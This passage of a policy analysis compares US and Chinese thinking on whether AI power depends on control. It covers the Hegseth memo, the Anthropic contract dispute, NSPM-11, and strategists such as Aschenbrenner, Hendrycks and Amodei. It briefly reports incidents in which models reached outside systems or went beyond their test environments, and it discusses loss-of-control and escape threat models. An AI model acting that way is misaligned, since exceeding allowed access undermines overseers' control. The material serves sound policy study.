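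The danger also comes up in work written for Chinese readers. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains officials, used the idea of an AI "Chernobyl" to argue in a Chinese journal for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Zeng co-led a report, published in English and Chinese, for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report covers loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence.

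There is better evidence for the milder charge that speakers change the emphasis. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) reverses them, and its website is only in English. In the document it presented in Paris, early-warning thresholds for catastrophic AI appear only in the English version. The Chinese version includes a call for early warning (预警) but no thresholds. The English version is the stronger commitment because a threshold would give a developer a definite point at which to act.

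Foreigners also start some of the discussion about losing control of AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe traveling to China that spring to make "the American case" on the subject, and a Chinese host might agree out of politeness. But experts from the two countries have discussed it quietly in unofficial talks for several years, according to a later Tsinghua CISS text, and quiet talks are a poor way to influence foreign opinion.

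Warnings given in Chinese aren't necessarily sincere, however. Logogram suspects that some scientists discuss AI safety partly to join a global class of farsighted experts. Spending is better evidence of concern because it is harder to fake. Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, while Huang's academy in Beijing has produced little safety research despite his warnings.

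Collections of quotations can't settle the matter, because compilers choose what supports their case. MIRI says its memo gathers statements showing China's "desire to coordinate". The memo quotes Zhang's remark about a stop button but not his attack on technological hegemony, and Ding's "gray rhino" remark but not his confidence in China's regulations. It also omits Ding's remark about brakes, which would have helped its case. It dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after the launch in Paris. Someone who wanted to show that China is racing could accurately quote Zhang's passage on hegemony, Li's June article and the state security minister's "main battlefield" remark, and leave readers with the opposite impression.

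## US defence policy from "governable" AI to "speed wins"

In 2022 the Pentagon argued that the US military needed trustworthy AI to stay ahead of its rivals. PLA writers have come close to this claim without making it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department, by then renamed the Department of War, that "speed wins". The White House has since required military AI to be "controllable", partly because it fears losing control to American companies.

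### From an off switch to a "force multiplier"

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A "governable" system must do what its designers intended and be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. People must also be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Pentagon's "governable" principle is close to the right to terminate an AI system in China's 2021 ethical norms, and both limit which systems are allowed. A system that nobody can switch off breaks the Pentagon's rule, but the Pentagon did not claim that such a system would be useless in war.

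Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Biden administration revised it in January 2023. According to the Department of War's summary of the revision, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must show that the weapon is reliable under realistic conditions. Any AI in the weapon must follow the 2020 principles, so it must be governable.

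The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the required "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. A commander who sends a drone to hunt radars over one valley for two hours might satisfy the rule by choosing the valley, the hours and the type of target.

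The main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help developers through it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that this was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". Ding Xuexiang's comparison with brakes rests on the same idea, that people move faster when they know they can do so safely.

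The Pentagon's June 2022 strategy on responsible AI presented that idea as a source of military power. It argued that without trust, troops and commanders would not use AI effectively and the public would not support it. It also said the department could not keep its competitive advantage unless responsible AI was prominent in its work. On this view, responsible AI is a "force multiplier", meaning that it lets the same troops achieve more.

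An army gains from AI only if its people use it. They will rely on a system only if they expect it to behave properly, and testing and the power to intervene give them reason to expect that. If a ship's missile-warning system has given false alarms all week and the crew has started to ignore it, the navy has paid for the system but the ship is no safer. Fielding a system early therefore brings little or no advantage if nobody trusts it. An official who thought only speed mattered would have to reject this argument.

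Chinese military experts were similarly linking trust to combat effectiveness at about the same time. But trust is different from control, and soldiers can trust an untrustworthy system. The argument that effectiveness depends on trust also weakens as weapons become more autonomous, since only the person who launches a missile that picks its own targets has to trust it. A careless rival could still benefit, because its soldiers might trust unreliable weapons and sometimes win with them.

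### The memo of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026) takes a different view of how to win in its AI strategy memo. Hegseth, who signed the memo, calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and wants officials to treat adoption rates and cycle time (how long it takes to field and improve a system) as "decisive variables".

Hegseth also requires the department's chief AI office to report every month on how quickly seven leading projects deploy AI, and to rank a longer list of projects by "speed and impact". Usage and effect on the mission will largely determine which projects get money. A measure of impact could reflect unreliability, since a system that strikes the wrong building doesn't help the mission. But Hegseth does not ask for a count of errors, near misses or failed attempts to stop a system.

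The seven projects carry very different risks. One gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial chatbots. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Hegseth demands the same pace of both projects.

In a paragraph headed "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The wording is ambiguous about testing. "Blockers to" testing would be whatever makes testing slow, and removing them could mean more tests, done sooner. But "other policies that inhibit" implies that testing is itself one of the things holding the military back. The second reading fits the rest of the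 paragraph better, because Hegseth then creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

He also wants the military to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion" because, he says, models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". Test results don't carry over from one model to the next, though a newer model may well make fewer mistakes, and keeping an old one can be dangerous too. A staff that has spent half a year learning where its planning assistant goes wrong will get a replacement that goes wrong in different places, and will have a month or less to find them.

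The memo does not use the words "governable" or "controllable". It uses "Responsible AI" once, in quotation marks, in a heading that continues "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under that heading, Hegseth bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" and asks for models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications.

Hegseth states one strict condition, in a passage ordering offices to share their data: "Our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it." He could have written the same about AI that its operators cannot control. Xi's drafters made a similar choice in April 2025, when they applied their strict condition to scientific breakthroughs.

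### What "imperfect alignment" means

In the memo's most disputed sentence, near the end of the paragraph on speed, Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", which could mean that an AI pursues the aims people intend (the technical sense) or that everyone agrees on a plan (the office sense).

The memo's wording suggests that "alignment" here means agreement between offices. Hegseth uses a form of the word twice more, both times to mean agreement between policies: his order is "aligned with" the administration's AI Action Plan, and the chief AI office must make sure that existing guidance "aligns with" the memo. The surrounding paragraph is about learning speed and adoption, and doesn't mention how models behave. On this reading, Hegseth accepts some duplicated work and some incompatible systems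 rather than wait for lawyers, budget staff and commands to agree.

Other evidence suggests that "alignment" here refers to the behavior of AI models. The document is an AI strategy, and someone on the staff that drafted it must have known what the word means to the companies the department buys from. The next paragraph is about frontier models, and the passage on "tuning" shows that Hegseth was also thinking about how models behave. If he meant models, he was telling the department to field AI that does not reliably do what people intend, because he thought waiting would be worse.

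Hegseth's speech of 12 January supports both readings. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, treats the speech and the January memos as parts of one "wartime-speed" agenda, which fits the complaint about slow offices. But Hegseth was also thinking about how models behave, since he told his audience that he would reject models that "won't allow you to fight wars" and that the department's AI "will not be woke". He worried that companies had restrained their models too much, whereas engineers who talk about imperfect alignment usually worry that a model will do things nobody asked for.

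The office reading is somewhat more likely, given how the memo uses the word elsewhere. If it is right, the sentence isn't about control of AI, and people who quote it as proof that the Pentagon accepts uncontrolled AI are mistaken. But the orders on testing and 30-day deployment still stand, and they are better evidence of how Hegseth ranks speed against control.

If he did mean models, the sentence contradicts the 2022 argument, because it implies that a poorly aligned system still brings an advantage, and a larger one than a better-aligned system that arrives late. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei predicted in *PLA Daily* in 2020 that great powers would reason this way about unsafe AI. However, "imperfect" is very different from "absent", and Hegseth did not say that a weapon nobody can direct would be worth having.

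### The case for speed

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has been the memo's main defender inside the department. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael thinks the military has used too little AI and now needs to get it to the whole workforce quickly. If he is right, caution has already done harm that the 2020 principles left out.

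Hegseth argues that speed produces better systems. He wants AI in operators' hands, feedback "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. This is a serious argument about reliability as well as pace, because soldiers find faults that don't show up on a test range. It works best where failures are small and easy to notice, as when a chatbot garbles a supply order and its users learn from the mistake with little harm done. It is weaker where users might discover a fault only after a drone swarm has attacked an allied convoy.

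Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, has made the best case that haste could reduce US military power. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth about a planned rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Gallego (2026) objected to any revision that would compress testing or curtail the human judgment of commanders and operators. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the rest of his argument. A weapon that kills friendly troops or a host country's civilians could lead that country to close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who knew this might deliberately trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

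Here the enemy turns an unreliable weapon against the country that owns it, without having to defeat that country in battle. This explains how a lack of control can lead to a lack of power, and does so more specifically than anything in the 2022 strategy. But Gallego was writing as a critic in the opposition party, so the letter doesn't show what the department's policy was.

### The dispute with Anthropic

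The January memo also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company that signs such a contract can't forbid a use that the law allows. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running in the department's systems, refused to sign.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes an appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department's chief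 information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The courts have ruled both ways. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department was free to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. The punishment included ordering federal agencies to cut ties with the company and telling military contractors they could not do unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the department in a separate challenge under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic was considering its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

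As with the Chinese texts, it helps to ask who or what each side in this dispute feared losing control to. Hegseth feared a supplier that could tell the military what it may do. Amodei publicly justified the limit on weapons by saying that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous ones, so the fear there was of the machine. On surveillance, the company feared the government. All three arguments are about control, but winning the one over a supplier's power wouldn't settle whether the models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

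There is a strong democratic argument for the department's position. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. If a company can veto lawful missions, the military doesn't fully control its own tools. An officer shouldn't discover mid-operation that a company's terms of service forbid the next step.

But "lawful" sets a lower bar for autonomous weapons than it appears to. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without Congress. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a company relies on the law of war and whatever limits the department keeps. The contract also gives the military authority over the model without ensuring that the model works as intended. Claude's refusals and errors come largely from Anthropic's training. A general may be authorized to use a model for targeting and still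 be unable to stop it from misidentifying a truck.

### "Controllable" returns in June

President Trump signed a new order on military and intelligence AI on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The drafters defined the last two words, which is more than most Chinese leaders' speeches offer for kekong:

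- "controllability" is the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to take corrective action as needed;
- "steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives.

The first is a looser version of "governable". Corrective action can include switching a system off, but the drafters didn't say so. The second is very close to what engineers mean by alignment. So if Hegseth's January sentence was about models, the president was now asking for assurance of a quality that Hegseth had said the department needed less of. The White House also wants standard methods for testing national security AI and wants to prioritize research on control.

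After its sentence on controllable AI, the memorandum addresses companies, requiring that no vendor or adversary be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects the memorandum to the dispute with Anthropic.

China's 2018 standard for information technology products makes nearly the same demand of suppliers. The US government has now put two of the senses of kekong, human control of the machine and protection from the supplier, into one paragraph, eight years after China wrote down the second. But the American fear is of a domestic company, while Chinese officials worry mostly about foreign ones.

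The ban on unapproved changes is also hard to reconcile with the January memo's 30-day deadline for deploying every new model. Officials will struggle to meet the deadline if they check each change carefully, so they may approve changes they haven't understood. A company that finds its model deceives users may also need the government's approval before it can repair the military's copy.

Under the three-way test, the requirement that AI be controllable counts as a limit on what agencies may adopt. The memorandum's broader goal has two parts, "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" and "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command". Nothing in the memorandum makes the advantage depend on control.

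Outside readers disagreed about which half mattered. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the assurances on civil liberties as "lip service". Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* is more favorable. It was written for an advocacy group that welcomed updated policies and more technical staff.

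### Which rules still apply

In his January memo, Hegseth did not cancel any of the older rules by name. But he told the chief AI office to bring existing guidance into line with the memo, so it was unclear how far the older rules still applied in practice.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ethical principles, including "governable" (2020) | Not rescinded by the January or June texts |
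| Responsible AI strategy (2022) | Not rescinded by name, but at odds with the January memo |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Still the governing text; an update was due by 3 September, and no new version has been reported |
| Biden's national security memorandum on AI (2024) | Rescinded in June 2026, with its associated guidance |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have waived any of the directive's requirements. DefenseScoop reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. The defense act for 2026 has a section on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review, for urgent need, but the new Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements" in general, and a directive is non-statutory. The January memo doesn't say which rule prevails.

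Some critics of the current policy want to change the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating its definitions because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. This disagreement matters more once AI systems recommend targets. If a person approves every recommendation within two seconds, the weapon may officially count as semi-autonomous while the machine chooses the targets.

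In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of the directive into law. Its draft defense bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, and that fail-safes allow manual control. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which drew mostly on a Democratic bill. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI. But the Arms Control Association points out that the office that would have to check whether weapons work against a real enemy faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

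On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027 and that a nominee for commander is due by 7 January. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", and doesn't mention human control. The Senate committee has proposed a similar command, but in the same bill as its rules on stopping weapons. According to the November planning memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress doesn't legislate. The command could then start work without those rules.

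## US civilian policy and strategists

In 2021 a commission created by Congress warned that leaders would not adopt unpredictable AI and operators would not use it. None of the main US civilian texts since then has stated as plainly that advantage requires control. The Trump administration kept a weaker version of the argument in its 2025 AI Action Plan, while President Trump put the lead over China first in his own remarks. Strategists outside government often see a lead as a way to gain time for work on control.

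| Date | Text | Result of the three-way test |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Report of the National Security Commission on AI | Condition of advantage, by way of adoption |
| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum on AI | Close to a condition of advantage |
| November 2024 | Congressional commission's call for an AGI program | None of the three |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | None of the three |
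| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Between a paired goal and a condition |
| June 2026 | Executive order on access to models before release | Paired goal |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Limit, but voluntary |

### The argument from adoption

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded in its *Final Report Executive Summary* that the United States must "act now" to field AI systems. It also complained that the government was not organizing to win the technology competition.

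In the chapter *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the NSCAI considered what would happen if AI systems routinely failed to work as designed, or were unpredictable in ways that could do serious harm. It predicted that leaders would refuse to adopt such systems and operators would avoid them, while Congress would withhold funding and the public would turn against them.

Together, the two passages make predictability a condition of advantage, because the United States must field AI to win and won't field AI that behaves unpredictably. Chinese planners had similar premises in 2017 and 2025 but never connected them. The engineer Wu Jiangxing connected them in Chengdu, five years after the American commission did.

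The commissioners asked for "justified confidence" rather than certainty. They took the term from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. An analyst who uses AI to sort old newspaper articles can live with some mistakes, but a crew that relies on it to identify incoming missiles needs far better evidence that it works.

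A system can be predictable and still have no off switch, so "predictable" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "controllable". But the commissioners also wanted agencies to monitor systems as they run, limit the damage when a component fails, and make sure people can step in.

Like the Pentagon's 2022 argument about trust, this one depends on people refusing to use bad systems. But the commissioners noted that people are prone to trust machines too much as well as too little. Two of the four obstacles, Congress and public opinion, are also weaker in a one-party state. China might therefore field a system that the United States would not, so someone could accept the argument and still fear a Chinese lead in badly controlled AI.

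President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came close to the same position. It warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless the government acted with "responsible speed" to use AI for national security and to ensure that American AI was safe, secure and trustworthy. The country could therefore lose ground by failing on safety as well as by moving slowly. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained why in a speech that day, saying that "uncertainty breeds caution". Officials who doubt that a system is safe take longer to try it and adopt it.

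The memorandum also directed the US AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests would cover hacking, weapons, and whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This ban was broader than the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima the next month, which covered only the decision itself. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum.

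### Leading first

On 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report to Congress. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" program dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the highest priority for AI in defense supply chains.

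The commissioners wrote that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", but their recommendation includes no plan for keeping such a system under control. The comparison with the Manhattan Project may help explain the omission. An atomic bomb isn't used until someone decides to use it, so the country that builds it controls it. The recommendation assumes the same would be true of an AGI, but it might not be.

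On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It ordered officials to find and undo measures taken under Biden's main AI order that stood in the way of that policy. The order set one condition for keeping the US lead, which was that the country "must" develop AI free from ideological bias or "engineered social agendas".

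So the order's only strict condition concerns the content of model outputs. Much Chinese regulation also covers outputs, but the Chinese testing standard openly demands loyalty to an ideology, while the American order asks developers to remove an ideology from their models. Neither requirement helps anyone stop a model that has escaped from a laboratory.

### The Action Plan's passage on control

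The order also called for a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. Its opening lines appear in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an excerpt with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The administration describes a race for "global dominance" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

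America's AI Action Plan discusses control later, under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict. That makes it hard to use advanced AI in defense or wherever lives are at stake. According to the plan, breakthroughs on these problems will leave the United States "better able to use AI systems to their fullest potential" in high-stakes national security work.

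The 2025 passage makes a milder form of the 2021 argument. The NSCAI predicted that people wouldn't use unpredictable AI at all, while the 2025 passage predicts only that they would use it less well. A general could accept this claim and still prefer a half-understood model today to a well-understood one in three years. But the passage clearly connects control of AI with military strength, which Xi's speeches do not.

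This call for investment comes under the tenth of 15 headings in the first part of the plan. The first is "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is therefore generous in placing the call at the plan's heart. But the drafters did give the work to particular agencies. They asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a program on all three problems with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, though they set no budget for it.

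### Access before release

Advanced hacking models led the administration to look more closely at AI before its release. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". He had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but objected to "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, mentions concerns that the earlier text could make the United States less competitive.

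Taft, another law firm, sets out the order's steps in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials first develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what score makes it a "covered frontier model". A company with such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. This way, the defenders of banks or power grids could get a new model before attackers do.

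The order mostly concerns control in the network-security sense, because US officials fear that hostile states and criminals will get a powerful tool. Whether a model is "covered" depends on how well it can hack, regardless of whether it obeys instructions or deceives its testers.

The drafters also ruled out using the order to create a mandatory license or permit. The White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "overreach" would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. As written, the order pairs innovation with security and lets developers decline to participate. However, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for stronger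 federal oversight.

Three days later, Trump signed the memorandum that requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is "controllable". The difference makes sense if the government is willing to set strict terms for what it buys but reluctant to regulate. It requires control over the AI its own staff will use, but only asks to see the AI that everyone else will use. However, a model that escaped from a company's laboratory could harm the government whether or not the government had bought it.

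### The calls to slow down

By September, the AI companies were asking for more restraint than the president was. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Stanciuc (2026) reports both in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

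Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI, partly because people could lose control of it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

Trump answered calls for an AI slowdown on 13 September at his golf resort in Ireland. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen.

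Trump denied that AI would get out of control, so he didn't address whether uncontrolled AI would bring power. Someone who thinks control is easy can accept that power depends on it, assume they already have it, and race anyway. Ding Xuexiang showed similar confidence in Davos. How hard officials think control will be therefore matters as much as whether they think it is necessary.

Other Republicans gave different reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and wanted companies to take the lead on safety. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and not to pretend they needed permission. He said they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In this view, control is a company's own business problem. But a company that slows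 down alone can lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei had asked for the waiver.

Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi, Trump said more bluntly that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and he compared the warnings to other "hoaxes" such as climate change. Trump sees brakes as a way to lose, whereas Ding had described them as what lets a driver speed up. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, also quotes his reason for not working with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

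### The accord of 29 September

Three days after that remark, Trump signed an accord on safety with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
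- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The first layer concerns control of the models themselves: companies must make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The wording followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had reached outside systems or gone beyond their test environments. Trump signed this page about alignment just after calling the warnings a hoax.

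It's a modest limit, though. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers specifies a test result that would make a company stop training or hold a model back, and the companies choose their own auditors.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

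The companies said they made the commitment partly because each should develop its technology in a way that builds trust with customers and the public. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that trust and innovation don't conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned". The NSCAI made the same argument about national advantage rather than sales. Nvidia sells the chips used for AI, so Huang has good reason to want both trust and speed.

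Trump did not extend this approach to international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi was hosting foreign leaders, so his remarks warrant the same caution as his Shanghai speech.

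### Aschenbrenner: a lead as time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research soon after reaching human level, and to compress decades of progress into a few years or less. He argued that the first country to reach that point would have a decisive military advantage, comparable to that of the American-led forces over Iraq in 1991.

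Aschenbrenner also thought that controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved problem, and that a rapid jump in intelligence could easily go wrong. Such a jump would be most dangerous in a close race, because neither side could risk stopping to fix a model that was behaving strangely. A country that was comfortably ahead could use some of its lead to work on alignment. He therefore saw a lead as a way to keep AI under control as well as a source of power. When he describes the military benefits of superintelligence, he assumes that control succeeds, since a system that ignored its owners would give them no advantage.

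The argument depends on the leading country choosing to use its lead to slow down, because the lead adds no safety otherwise. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that this was a reason not to slow down. Aschenbrenner could reply that Trump didn't believe the danger was real, and that a government which had seen it firsthand would act differently.

### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: fear of any winner

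*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejected the plan for an AI Manhattan Project, arguing that China would not let the United States build a superintelligence unopposed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers two outcomes of a state's rush to build a superintelligent AI. The state could keep control of the AI and use it to dominate every other state, or lose control and put everyone in danger, itself included. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case. They could spy on it, sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centers. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy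 with nuclear deterrence.

This makes control a condition of advantage more clearly than most US government texts do, since a state gains nothing from AI it can't control. It also shows that this condition doesn't always calm a rivalry. Even if a government sees no reason to copy a reckless rival because it believes uncontrolled AI is worthless to its owner, it may have a strong reason to attack that rival.

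The standoff requires each side to know when the other has gone too far and to be able to wreck the other's project without starting a war, and both conditions are doubtful. Software leaves fewer visible traces than a missile silo, and a company can divide its training among several sites. A state that thought its rival was weeks from success might also strike on poor information.

### RAND: several problems at once

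Mitre and Predd (2025), of the research organization RAND, were less sure that there is a single finish line. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* lists the dangers as sudden "wonder weapons", wider shifts in power, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, artificial entities that act on their own, and instability between states. They were unsure whether AGI would produce a wonder weapon at all.

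Mitre and Predd place loss of control under their fourth problem and give it equal standing with military advantage. They warned that a policy aimed at one problem could make another worse. For example, a crash program to get the wonder weapon first could frighten a rival into attacking and leave less time to check whether the AI obeys. They neither assume that AI will be controllable nor treat a lead over rivals as the way to control it. Their position is closest to the paired goal category, but they explain how the two goals conflict, which writers in that category usually don't do.

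### Amodei: slowing down from in front

Amodei's proposals come closest to Aschenbrenner's idea of using up a lead. In January 2026 he argued against giving China's AI industry "a giant boost" while it was still several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). He later compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings* (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Xi expressed a similar worry in Shanghai, but Amodei also came to favor delaying the technology.

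Under his September plan, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation. Its most unusual part is a speed limit on using AI to help build its successor, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can be used for that work. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself.

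Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips because they protect the American lead, and this plan relies on that lead to allow time for caution. If China were six months behind and did not wait, one 90-day pause would use up half the lead, and a second would use up the rest. Chinese officials see the controls as a pretext for holding their country back, so the third part of the plan makes the coordination it calls for harder to achieve.

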